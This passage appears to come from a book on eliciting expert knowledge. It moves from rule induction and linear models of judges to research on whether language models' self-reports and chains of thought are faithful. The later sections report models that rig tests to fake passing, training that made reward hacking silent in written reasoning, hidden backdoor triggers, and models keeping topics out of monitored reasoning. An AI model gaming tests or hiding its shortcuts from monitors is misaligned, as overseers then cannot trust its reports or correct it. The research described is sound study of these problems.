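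Each expert-stated rule listed significant signs and merely confirmatory ones. The researchers assumed that the significant signs should count for 80% of the score and the confirmatory ones for 20%, and they averaged the signs within each list. In one of their examples, a plant with mildew on the upper surface of its leaves shows all the significant signs of powdery mildew and one of the two confirmatory ones, so powdery mildew scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Downy mildew grows on the lower surface, but the plant shows the other six of that disease's seven significant signs, so downy mildew scores 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.79, and the program offers it as an alternative. A pathologist would presumably give the side of the leaf far more than a seventh of the weight assigned to significant signs.

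The researchers averaged the conditions of the induced rules too, but the induction program had picked those conditions because they separated the diseases in the recorded cases, while the expert-stated rules had not been fitted this way. An earlier run of the experiment suggests how much this mattered. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, reports that on 376 new plants the rules of the pathologist Barry Jacobsen were right 83% of the time and the induced rules more than 99%. Jacobsen then worked hard to improve his rules with the computer's help and got them to 93%. PUFF's expert had corrected his rules from the beginning, as each case exposed a fault. Much of the soybean gap therefore seems to be due to the expert's rules being an uncorrected first draft. The induced rules were still more accurate than Jacobsen's improved ones, and he adopted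 them as his own reference material.

The induction program also relied on experts to choose the 35 features that described each soybean plant, such as the colour of a canker or the month the disease appeared. Inferring rules from photographs of fields would have been much harder.

Induced rules can be accurate even when they leave out a symptom that a pathologist would check. The rule for purple seed stain accepted either of two sets of conditions. The shorter set was normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, and did not require the seeds to be purple. This presumably worked because the other fourteen diseases in the collection rarely fitted that description. The rule might misdiagnose a new disease that discoloured the seeds, whereas a pathologist would notice the wrong colour.

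Rules inferred from an expert's decisions also reproduce errors in the recorded data. Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham reanalysed a public copy of the soybean data around 1990, and her notes appear in Bloedorn and Edwards (1992), *Soybean data explanation*. For one leaf disease, the expert's rule specified normal or high rainfall, while the induced rule specified normal or low rainfall. The public data matched the induced rule, but a second file from Michalski's group matched the expert's, so she could not tell which was right. In the public copy, 144 plants were recorded as having normal stems that had fallen over, apparently because someone had swapped the codes for yes and no. Correcting such errors changed her results very little. She could not reproduce the published results for the expert-stated rules, but her copy differed from the original data, so this is weak evidence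 against those results.

### Growing a decision tree

Donald Michie, whose phrase Feigenbaum had shortened to "knowledge engineering", became the most energetic promoter of induction. His Edinburgh laboratory had concluded from its own tests that the more complex a skill is, the less of it an expert can state. He pointed out that masters teach apprentices mainly through well-chosen examples, and thought a program could learn the same way.

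The method Michie promoted came from Ross Quinlan, an Australian computer scientist. While visiting Stanford in 1978, Quinlan tried an exercise that Michie had set for a class there, and solved it by extending an algorithm that the psychologist Earl Hunt had published in the 1960s. His version, ID3, produces a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a decision.

Suppose the engineer takes eight of Ray's decisions about warm pumps from the log at the waterworks.

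| Case | Bearing above 80 | Risen more than 10 since morning | Pump started that morning | Ray's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Shut down |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Leave running |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Shut down |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | Shut down |
| 5 | No | No | No | Leave running |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | No | Shut down |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes | Leave running |
| 8 | No | No | Yes | Leave running |

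ID3 selects the feature that removes the most uncertainty about the decision. If a share p of the cases in a group have one decision and a share q have the other, the group's uncertainty is −p log₂ p − q log₂ q bits. This is 1 bit when the decisions are evenly split, as they are here, and 0 when they are all the same.

Splitting the cases by whether the temperature has risen gives one group of five and another of three. In the first group, Ray shut down four pumps and left one running, so the group's uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72. He left all three pumps in the second group running, so that group's uncertainty is 0. The average, weighted by group size, is 5/8 × 0.72 + 3/8 × 0 = 0.45. Knowing whether the temperature has risen therefore removes 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 bits of uncertainty. This reduction is called the information gain.

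The same sum gives a gain of 0.31 for whether the pump was started that morning and only 0.19 for whether the bearing is above 80, which is the manual's rule. ID3 therefore tests the rise first. One group still contains both decisions, so it repeats the calculation there and finds that the starting time separates them completely:

- Has the bearing risen more than 10 degrees since the morning?
  - No: leave the pump running.
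  - Yes: did someone start the pump that morning?
    - Yes: leave it running.
    - No: shut it down.

The tree captures Ray's concern with how fast a bearing heats up and a sensible exception for a cold pump that is warming up. Ray did not have to state either. The tree omits the manual's 80-degree limit because the limit adds nothing for these eight cases. Ignoring it is still unsafe, because if the log contains no pump that slowly heated up to 120 degrees over a week, the tree will leave such a pump running.

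When there are thousands of cases, ID3 starts with a small selection of them. It grows a tree, finds cases that the tree gets wrong, adds some of those to the selection, and grows a new tree from scratch. ID3 can discard the old tree because growing a new one takes only seconds, whereas an expert correcting ripple-down rules patches the existing rules.

### Who chooses the features

The engineer's table already contained most of the answer because somebody had recorded the temperature rise since the morning. If the table had held only the morning and current temperatures, ID3 could not have subtracted one from the other. It tests one column at a time, so it would have needed a clumsy series of tests to approximate the difference.

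Brian Bloomfield, a researcher at the Open University, made this objection with a simpler example in *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, a critique from the late 1980s. He gave a commercial program based on ID3 ten points on a graph and told it which ones lay on the line Y = X. The obvious rule is that the two coordinates are equal. The program instead divided the graph into blocks of "yes" and "no", which classified the ten points correctly but would get many others wrong. He also noted that a single extra case could lead to a substantially different decision tree, and he asked why experts who can't explain their decisions should be any better at choosing features and examples.

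Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction*, replied that experts' ability to supply good examples was "a regular empirical finding", and cited the soybean study. They added that a rule can use only the terms available for describing the cases, and that this limits handwritten rules just as much. They also argued that induction helps an expert find missing features. For example, without the column for pumps started that morning, cases 4 and 7 in Ray's log would look identical but have different decisions. The engineer could show Ray the two cases and ask how they differed, which is easier to answer than how he decides. Michie declared a commercial interest, as a director of the company that sold the program.

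Bloomfield disagreed in *More comments on rule induction*, pointing out that a feature can remove a contradiction without being relevant. If case 4 happened on a Tuesday and case 7 on a Friday, the day of the week would separate them just as well as the starting time. To justify choosing the starting time, the expert has to reflect on reasons, which induction was supposed to avoid. Bloomfield also knew of a chess expert who had found having to supply examples "traumatic".

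Bloomfield is right about the reasons, but the objection isn't a strong case for going back to interviews. More examples of decisions would soon show that the day of the week doesn't matter, and the pathologists' features were good enough for the soybean program. Experts seem to be better at naming which factors matter than at saying how much each one matters, and psychologists had been studying the ability to report those weights separately for years.

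### Fitting a formula to a judge

Suppose Ray rates how urgently each of 100 pumps needs repair, from 0 to 100, using three readings on the same scale: heating, vibration and age. A statistician can find the weights that best reproduce his ratings, perhaps

urgency = 0.7 × heating + 0.2 × vibration + 0.1 × age.

This formula is a linear model of the judge. The statistician can ask Ray what weights he thinks he uses and compare them with the weights in the formula. If she later learns which pumps broke down, she can also check whether the formula predicted the breakdowns better than Ray did, even though she derived it from his ratings.

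A formula inferred from an expert's decisions is often more accurate than the expert. In 1970, the American psychologist Lewis Goldberg compared such models with the clinical psychologists they imitated, who diagnosed patients from the results of a personality test. The models were usually somewhat more accurate. *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering* (Bolger, 1995) explains that these models do better because they are consistent. An expert may rate a pump at 60 on Monday and 45 on Friday with the same readings, while the formula gives the same answer both days.

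If the formula leaves out only the random error in Ray's judgments, his correlation with the truth equals the formula's correlation with the truth multiplied by the correlation between Ray and the formula. If those two are 0.5 and 0.8, Ray's correlation with the truth is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, lower than the formula's 0.5 because the formula applies his policy without the random error.

But the formula can miss good judgment as well as error. Bolger describes "broken-leg cues", a term from the psychologist Paul Meehl. Someone's habits may predict very well where they will go this evening, until you learn that they have broken a leg. Such facts are too rare to be given a weight in a formula, but studies of loan officers provide some evidence that experts are good at spotting them. Experts may also combine signs in ways that a simple sum can't represent, although Bolger notes that these combinations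 often rest on very few cases and turn out to be illusory.

The margin between model and judge is also often small. Bolger suspects that many of the tasks in these studies, especially in clinical psychology, limit how well anyone can perform. Modelling experts is also less attractive when they have little expertise. A review of more than 50 comparisons found that training made clinical judgements more accurate but that years of experience added almost nothing.

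The comparison of weights matters more for elicitation. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the research in 1971 and found that judges tend to overestimate the importance they give to minor factors and underestimate their reliance on a few major ones. Ray might say his weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 when heating accounts for most of his ratings. A program built with his stated weights would make the same kind of ranking errors as the soybean experts' rules.

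Ray's answer may not be wrong. If hot bearings usually vibrate too, quite different weights may fit his ratings almost equally well, so a statistician can't easily tell which sign he is responding to. He may also have taken "importance" to mean how much a factor ought to matter, or how much it would matter in an extreme case.

Reilly and Doherty later found that judges know more about their weights than their own statements suggest. They showed each person several sets of weights, one fitted to that person's decisions and the others to other people's, and many could pick out their own. This test includes Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders, because a judge who knew only the standard view of what matters could not choose between the sets. Carlson had similarly recognised the difference between male and female chicks in a sketch without having stated it as a rule. An engineer can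 therefore fit the weights first and then ask the expert to correct them.

### What a language model found in 320 tutoring exchanges

Linear models and decision trees need someone to turn each case into a row of features. A language model can read the cases as they are and write its conclusions in ordinary sentences. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether advice produced this way would help beginners more than advice from expert interviews.

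They studied how to respond when a child makes a mistake in mathematics. An earlier team had collected 700 short online exchanges between tutors and pupils in the first five grades, each ending in a mistake and a novice tutor's reply. Expert teachers had then written what they would have said. In one exchange, a child says that Mike, who had four cookies and ate three, has ten left. The novice praises the attempt and awards a point. The expert also praises the attempt, but suggests drawing four cookies and erasing three.

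The earlier team had also used cognitive task analysis to interview four expert tutors, and turned what they said into a three-step framework: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Each step had a menu of options, such as "Provide a hint" or "Encourage the student".

Cho and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the experts' thinking from 320 of the exchanges, including both replies to each mistake. It produced an eight-step guide. They also had it write one guide without seeing any exchanges, and another from the exchanges but with only three steps, to match the interview framework.

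They then recruited people online who had never tutored mathematics and randomly assigned them to one of the guides or to none. Everyone saw the same three examples of expert replies and then replied to five mistakes from exchanges that GPT-4o had not used to make the guides. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The gap in the table is the expert's average score minus the novice's for the same mistakes, after statistical adjustment.

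| Guidance | Novices | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4o's guide without exchanges | 85 | 0.482 |
| Guide from exchanges, three steps | 94 | 0.463 |
| Framework from expert interviews | 87 | 0.429 |
| Guide from exchanges, free format | 91 | −0.088 |

The guide in the last row narrowed the gap by 0.517 points more than the interview framework did, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This difference is small on a ten-point scale but large compared with the 0.843-point gap between untrained novices and experts. With the guide, novices scored about the same as experts, though the estimate is too imprecise to show that their scores were equal.

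Most of the improvement was in warmth. The guide from the exchanges did better than the interview framework by 0.818 points for caring, but the two did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, for usefulness. The guide's second step is to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies from novices who read it opened with something like "Good try". About 40% did so with the guide that GPT-4o wrote without exchanges, which mentions a supportive tone near the end.

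Cho and colleagues take the result as support for Polanyi, since the experts' behaviour contained something that did not come up in the interviews, but that seems too strong. Praising a child's effort is not hard to put into words, and the interview framework does include encouragement as one of many options. The surgeons who taught colonoscopy left out things they could state when asked, and the four tutors may have done the same. University teaching websites also give similar generic advice. When GPT-4o wrote replies itself, those based on two such sets of tips scored about as well overall as those based on the guide from the exchanges, though the guide's replies were more useful.

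The format may also explain part of the difference. A novice can follow eight plain instructions more easily than a menu of strategies, and when GPT-4o had to fit its findings into three steps, its guide was no better than the interview framework. But format can't be the whole explanation, because the guide GPT-4o wrote without exchanges had nine plain steps and also did no better. Each group of novices saw only one guide, so the result could depend on the wording of a single sentence about effort. Rewriting the interview material as eight instructions would be a simple way to test the effect of format.

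GPT-4o's scores deserve some trust. Eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies without knowing where they came from, and their rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness. Scores from Grok, another company's model, showed a similar pattern. But the agreement was weaker for usefulness, which ought to matter more to a child who is stuck, and the experiment did not measure whether any child learned anything.

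GPT-4o is now an old model. Cho and colleagues got broadly similar results for machine-written replies with two newer Claude models from 2025, but the guides produced by the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku did not improve its replies. A current model might well find subtler things in the exchanges than the value of praise, and perhaps more than a novice could use in a few minutes of reading.

### Programs that perform without readable rules

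Induction rarely produces a guide in plain English. Quinlan's most impressive tree dealt with a chess ending in which one side has a king and rook and the other a king and knight. It had to recognise whether the side with the knight was lost within three half-moves, which can take a master half a minute. Michie recounts that Quinlan first worked out 49 features, and that ID3 then grew the tree from 715 positions in 34 seconds. The best program Quinlan could write by hand had taken him months, was no more accurate and ran five times slower. But the tree had 84 tests and was "completely opaque" to a chess master who looked at it.

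Michie's colleagues saw the same thing in fault-finding for circuit boards and in process control. He thought this did not matter for some uses, but he was uneasy about such programs in nuclear power stations. He proposed that people divide a problem into small parts and induce a short rule for each. WILLARD, a program that forecast severe thunderstorms, had 30 such parts and learned them from about 140 examples. EARL, which diagnosed faults in large electrical transformers, gave the same diagnosis as its expert in all 30 test cases. Both could explain their conclusions. But somebody who understands storms or transformers has to decide what the parts are, so the engineer must again ask an expert how the job is organised.

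A tree, like PUFF's rules, may not show how the expert reaches his decisions, even if it is short and readable. It also gives no reasons for its tests. An engineer who interviews Ray can ask why he lets a pump heat up just after it starts. The tree records only that he leaves such pumps running, so nobody can tell from it what he would do if one heated up twice as fast as usual.

By the 1990s, induction was one of several ways to build a knowledge base from cases. *Applications of Machine Learning and Rule Induction* (Langley and Simon, 1995) reviews it alongside others, including neural networks, which store what they learn as numerical connection strengths rather than as a list of tests that a chess master could examine. Large language models are neural networks with billions of these numbers, adjusted during training on text that includes the work of many experts. Someone who wants to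 know how such a model does a task can collect its decisions and fit a rule to them, as Goldberg did with psychologists, and can also ask the model to explain in words.

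## Asking a language model how it did something

Someone who wants to know how a language model does a task is in much the same position as the engineer facing Ray. Nobody wrote the model's rules, so nobody can look them up. The person can study the model's decisions or ask it, and it will answer at once in good English. A model's statement about how it produced an answer or how it tends to behave is a self-report. A self-report is faithful if it identifies what determined the behaviour, rather than just a plausible cause.

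### How a model differs from a human expert

If the engineer asks Ray twice about the same August afternoon, his first answer will influence his second. A model starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones, unless someone has given it a memory, so she can give it the same case a thousand times and change one detail each time. For example, she can set the pump to 70 that morning and see how the model responds, whereas she could only ask Ray what he would have done.

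Researchers can train a language model on thousands of decisions that follow a formula they chose, without showing it the formula, and then ask it how it decides. They know the right answer in advance, so they can check what the model reports. They can also record the numbers inside the model while it works, and alter some of them to see what changes. Ericsson and Simon could do neither with people, so they had to rely on a theory of memory to judge what someone could report.

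On the other hand, a model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about how people do things, including textbooks, worked solutions and explanations of why somebody chose one thing over another. It can therefore give a sensible account of diagnosing pumps whether or not it diagnoses them that way. Nisbett and Wilson compared people's explanations with the guesses of outsiders. A model performs the task but can also guess as a very well-read outsider would, so a sensible account from a model is even weaker evidence of its method than one from Ray is of his.

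As Eftekharizadeh explains in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a model's account of how it did something comes from a separate computation that starts from the conversation so far, including the answer already given. The model doesn't look back as Ray does when he remembers putting his ear to the casing. The computation may draw on whatever produced the answer, or it may take the answer as given and build a reason for it.

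### Carrying the one

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two sets of internal steps running in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and many pages of the model's training text must describe it. But when the researchers traced how the model had produced 95 in that same conversation, they found no carrying.

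One explanation for the mismatch is that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but it learned to add through millions of small adjustments to its internal numbers, which no text describes. Nothing in its training required the explanation to match the method. Similarly, Polanyi's cyclist learned to ride without having to explain correctly how he does it.

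Šekrst and Geld point out that the researchers traced a substitute network, trained to imitate the original while keeping its parts readable, so their tracing holds for the original only as far as the imitation is good. The researchers reduced this doubt by interfering with the steps. For example, the last-digit step for 6 and 9 also helped the model predict the year 1995 in a journal citation. When they replaced it with the step for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as it should if the step does what they thought.

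The question "how did you get that?" is arguably ambiguous. Someone who asks it often wants to know why the answer is right, and carrying the one is a good reason. Compton and Jansen thought experts also respond to such questions by justifying their answers. But an engineer who wanted the model's own method would have written down the method taught in school instead.

A model's wrong explanation of how it does addition is harmless, but it matters more when an explanation leaves out something that should not have affected the answer. Eftekharizadeh tested this with 2,116 multiple-choice questions, adding before each one a sentence saying that an expert in the field had settled on a particular option, which was always wrong. Without the sentence, three small models chose that option about 22% of the time. Adding the sentence raised that rate by 64 to 68 percentage points, so roughly three-quarters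 of the wrong choices they made with the sentence present were due to it.

Eftekharizadeh then asked the models why they had chosen the option. Three of the four models attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of their explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

The result resembles that of the stocking experiment, but no shopper could have noticed the effect of position on her own choice, whereas a model could have repeated the sentence about the expert, which was in its prompt. The request may have discouraged this by ending with "Because", which invites an argument for the option more than an explanation of how the model chose it. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would do. Still, the results show that something can determine most of a model's wrong answers and hardly appear in its explanations.

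### Written reasoning as a think-aloud record

Many current models write a chain of thought, sometimes several pages long, before they answer. This text is the closest thing a model has to Ray's muttering over the weak pump. Because it comes before the answer, the model can't be constructing it to fit an answer it has already written. The model also reads its earlier words as it writes each new one, so it can use an intermediate result in the text to work out the answer.

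However, Ray's words were a by-product of his work, while companies train their models to write reasoning that leads to good answers. A chain of thought can lead to a good answer even if it leaves out an influence that mattered or includes steps that made no difference.

Researchers test for omissions by planting a hint. They ask the model a question with and without the hint, and when the answer switches to the one the hint suggested, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) made this test widely known. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's newest models, mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where its answer switched.

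The figure depends on how the researchers count switches. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 50 of those cases, a rate of 25%. Some of those switches may be due to chance, because a model's answers vary between runs. If 30 of the 1,000 answers would have switched to the same option on a second run without the hint, then the hint caused only about 170 of the switches, and the model was right not to mention it in the other 30. The rate is then 50/170, or 29%. Researchers can remove most of this uncertainty by asking the model each question many times, which no experimenter could do with a shopper.

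Even after a generous correction, most of the influences go unmentioned. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations old, and newer models may do better or worse, so anyone who relies on a model's chain of thought needs to repeat the test on that model.

An incomplete record can still be useful. Naru News describes a 2025 experiment at OpenAI on models that quit a set of software tests early to make it look as if their program had passed. A monitoring program that saw only what the model did caught 60% of these cases, while one that also read the chain of thought caught 95%. As the psychologist Duncker warned about human protocols, leaving something out of the record shows very little, so "I'll skip the tests" in a chain of thought is good evidence of what the model is about to do, but its absence is not good evidence that the model will run them.

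#### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasoning a worse record of how it did a task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking reached the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly, such as rigging a test so that faulty code passes. The run did not contribute to any model that Google released.

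Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results in which words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

These percentages measure different things, but they can be roughly combined. Of every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 were silent and 89 were mentioned. If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end, 46 silent and 80 mentioned. Silent shortcuts had therefore roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones had fallen by about a tenth. The vocabulary of hacking fell much further, so anyone who judged the training by counting suspicious words would have wrongly thought it a great success.

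In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from whatever assigned the penalty, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate. This suggests that the penalty on the text, rather than training in general, caused the change, although it is only one comparison between small runs. Naru News reports a similar result from OpenAI, whose model cheated less under such a penalty but did not stop, and no longer mentioned the cheating in its reasoning.

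Training made the model less likely to write certain sentences, while signs of the shortcuts themselves became more common. This could happen without the model wanting to hide anything. An elicitor still faces much the same problem as she would at a bank that disciplined any employee who admitted treating a £5,200 estate as if it were under the £5,000 limit. Everyone would tell her the official rule, and she would learn nothing about what they did.

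Models also differ in how well they can control this text on request, for instance by keeping a topic out of it. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, better than newer models, and that nobody knew when Google released it because no test for the ability existed. If a model can leave something out of its written reasoning on request and still solve the problem, then an omission is even weaker evidence that the model didn't use what it left out.

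### Habits learned without a description

A language model's explanations of how it did arithmetic fail partly because the model was trained on so many human explanations. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to behave in a way that no text describes and then asking it about that behavior.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples that displayed a habit without naming it. In one set, the model always took the riskier of two financial choices. In another, it wrote code with security flaws and did not point them out. The researchers then asked the models about themselves in new conversations without examples. The models described the habits fairly well, and one wrote that its code was insecure.

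They also trained models to misbehave only when the conversation contained a particular trigger. The models could sometimes report whether they had such a trigger, but they could not name it when asked directly. This would frustrate a knowledge engineer, who can't use a rule without knowing its conditions.

The successful reports can't have come from reading about the habit, because the training examples never described it. But they may involve less self-knowledge than they seem to. A model that has learned to choose whatever is bold may choose the word "bold" when asked to describe itself for the same reason it would choose a bold investment. The description would be true, but the model would have produced it without using any information about its past decisions. The reports are also too coarse for the engineer to write a rule from, since that would require knowing how large a gain makes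 the model accept a given risk.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues asked for that sort of detail in another 2025 study. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays according to hidden weights. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) uses the same design and describes it in full.

Each set of weights belongs to an invented person buying a particular kind of thing. Gregor Samsa, for example, is choosing a washing machine, and cares to different degrees about five features, including noise and price. The researchers score each machine by scaling each feature from 0 to 1, multiplying it by Samsa's weight for it, and adding up the results. Samsa prefers the machine with the higher total.

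Suppose Samsa's weights are −0.9 for noise and −0.3 for price, and the machines are otherwise the same. A cheap, loud machine scores 0.75 for noise and 0.25 for price, for a total of −0.9 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 0.25 = −0.75. A more expensive, quieter one scores 0.25 for noise and 0.75 for price, for a total of −0.9 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 0.75 = −0.45, so Samsa takes the quieter machine. The model's training data includes many such choices but none of the weights.

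Afterwards, the researchers fit a formula to the model's choices, as a statistician would with Ray's ratings of pumps. In separate conversations, they ask the model to state Samsa's weights as numbers. The correlation between the stated and fitted weights measures how faithful the self-report is. Because the researchers chose the hidden weights at random, a guess based on common sense about washing machines, such as that buyers care most about price, would be right only by luck.

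Plunkett and colleagues found that the models' stated weights matched the weights behind their choices more closely than guessing would explain. That is better than Slovic and Lichtenstein would have expected of human judges, who tend to overstate the minor factors. The task was also easier, because the choices followed a simple weighted sum and the models knew which five features to report on, whereas Ray's engineer had to find out what the features were.

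### Skill first, report later

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of openly available models, and measured the choices and the reports at several points in training. The largest model had 32 billion parameters. The figures are correlations averaged over 100 invented people.

| Point in training | Choices and hidden weights | Reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
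| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier checkpoint, the model already chose well, but its account of how it chose was nearly useless. By the later checkpoint, its choices were slightly better and its account was good, although nobody had trained it to give one. This is the reverse of Feigenbaum's shoe-tying example, because more practice at the skill made the model able to describe it.

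An engineer can't count on this happening. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well as the largest one, with correlations of around 0.9, but never became good at reporting how they chose. For two of them, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the correlations for reporting ended up negative, so their reports tended to be the opposite of how they actually chose. Atkinson and colleagues also tried two sizes of Google's Gemma 4. Only the larger one gave strongly faithful reports, and it did so without the long delay.

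Before this training, all but the smallest Qwen3 model gave reports that matched their choices better than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the reports, so a model that preferred cheap washing machines would also report that price mattered. A test on ordinary preferences would have counted this agreement as self-knowledge. Most of the models lost the agreement once training had replaced those preferences with random ones.

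Atkinson and colleagues looked inside the largest model to find out why its reports had improved. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. They removed what the model had learned, a few layers at a time, and found that the later checkpoint held the preferences five or six layers earlier than the earlier checkpoint did. They propose that the parts of a model that put things into words can use only information that reaches them early enough.

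They tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, whose reports had been poor when all its layers were trained. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became markedly more faithful. This is better evidence than the shift in the larger model, because the researchers deliberately changed where the preferences were learned and the reports improved. It suggests that whether a model can report some piece of know-how depends partly on where in the network training put it. If so, two models could do a job equally well even though only one could usefully report how it did it.

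### Comparing a model with its near double

Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders can be much stricter for a language model, because the outsider can be a nearly identical model. If the first model still describes itself better than the outsider describes it, researchers say it has privileged access.

Siyuan Song and colleagues ran such a test on 21 open models in 2025, using grammar and word prediction. A language model assigns every sentence a probability, so researchers can measure directly whether it gives "the keys are on the table" a higher probability than "the keys is on the table". They can also ask the model which sentence is grammatical. Song and colleagues checked whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted those of a very similar model. The models did well at the task by either measure but showed no sign of privileged access.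 Each model's answers seemed to reflect knowledge of English that the similar model shared.

Grammar may be a poor subject for finding self-knowledge. If two models have nearly the same knowledge of it, an accurate report about one will also fit the other, leaving very little for privileged access to explain. A model with random preferences has something of its own to report. Song and colleagues also tested the models without further training, and a model might be able to learn to report on itself with training.

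*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether models could learn to describe features, which are patterns inside a model that respond to particular kinds of text. For example, a feature that responds to Tokyo, New York and Paris might be described as "city names". Existing tools had already labelled many features of Llama 3.1 8B, a model made by Meta. Li and colleagues trained that model and several others to produce these labels, then tested them on 1,550 features not used in training.

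They also tested the trained models on whole internal states, which combine many features at once. The first column of scores shows how closely the descriptions matched the existing labels, and the second shows how well the descriptions predicted where in a text the state would be active. A perfect score in either column is 100.

| Model giving the description | Held-out features | Whole states |
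|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the model being described | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to follow instructions | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, much larger | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, from another company | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| No model: reuse the label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Li and colleagues read their results as evidence of privileged access, and the result for Qwen3 8B, the last model in the table, supports that reading. Qwen3 8B is capable, but on whole states it did worse than reusing old labels. The larger Llama also did much worse than the smaller one it was describing.

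But the predecessor did as well as the model itself, and so did the instruction-trained version on held-out features. The advantage seems to come from being built like the model rather than from being the same model, and Li and colleagues found that models explained each other better the more similar they were. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard this is not quite self-knowledge, since a sufficiently similar outsider can match it. That may not matter to an engineer, who can train a related model to explain the original without changing it.

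The task is also quite different from asking an expert how he works. The researchers put an internal state into the explaining model where a word would normally go and ask what the state stands for. The model describes the state it is given and does not have to notice anything about its own work. The labels come from automatic tools, so a score of 100 would mean perfect agreement with those tools.

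Another test by Li and colleagues is closer to an interview. The explaining model has to predict whether an answer would change if someone removed part of the question, such as a hint that the answer is B. This is like the engineer asking "what if the pump had been at 70?", except that the researchers can remove the hint and check the prediction. Models had an advantage in explaining themselves on this test too.

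### Training a model to describe itself

If ordinary training doesn't make a model's descriptions agree with its behaviour, the obvious remedy is to train for that agreement. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Position*. Most training scores one answer at a time. If a model says it would refuse a request and then carries it out, each answer may look fine on its own, so the training can't penalise the inconsistency.

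They propose scoring sets of answers together. A researcher asks the model which of two requests it would refuse, then gives it both. The score, φ, is 0 if the model does what it said and −1 if it doesn't. One way to use the score is to train the model to maximise

ordinary training score + λ × average φ,

where λ sets how much consistency counts. The ordinary score has to stay in, because a model that refused everything, and said so, would be perfectly consistent.

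Training can raise φ by changing the description to match the behaviour or by changing the behaviour to match the description. Pres and colleagues see a use for both, and changing the behaviour would help if a model's stated standards were better than its conduct. But it would be a mistake for an engineer who wants to learn how the model already does something. If a model says it adds by carrying the one, training it to add that way might make it start doing so. Its report would then be true, but the method she had asked about would be gone. She can avoid this by freezing a copy of the model, taking all the behaviour from the copy, and training only the reports.

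The evidence that such training works is encouraging but still narrow. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models to report the weights behind some of their choices, and the models also became more accurate about choices they hadn't been trained to report on. But Pres and colleagues also mention an experiment in which training for consistency made some specially constructed models more likely to agree with whatever a user believed.

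The scoring also has to compare self-reports with separately measured behaviour. Google's penalty applied directly to the words, which came to look better while the behaviour got worse. Rewarding explanations for sounding frank would probably produce ones that sounded frank, whether or not they were accurate.

### What a transcript leaves open

Suppose a planted sentence changes a model's answer, but the model's explanation never mentions it. Eftekharizadeh points out two ways this could happen. The model may have built the explanation from the answer alone, or the sentence may have shaped the explanation without appearing in it, perhaps by affecting which arguments the model gave for the wrong option. Both would produce the same transcript, so collecting more transcripts can't show which one happened.

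Eftekharizadeh found that evidence from inside the model can also easily mislead. In one model, an internal pattern indicated almost perfectly which option the planted sentence had named. Altering this pattern while the model was explaining itself changed the explanation stage more than altering a random pattern of the same general shape did. Many researchers would have stopped there and concluded that the model was using its record of the sentence.

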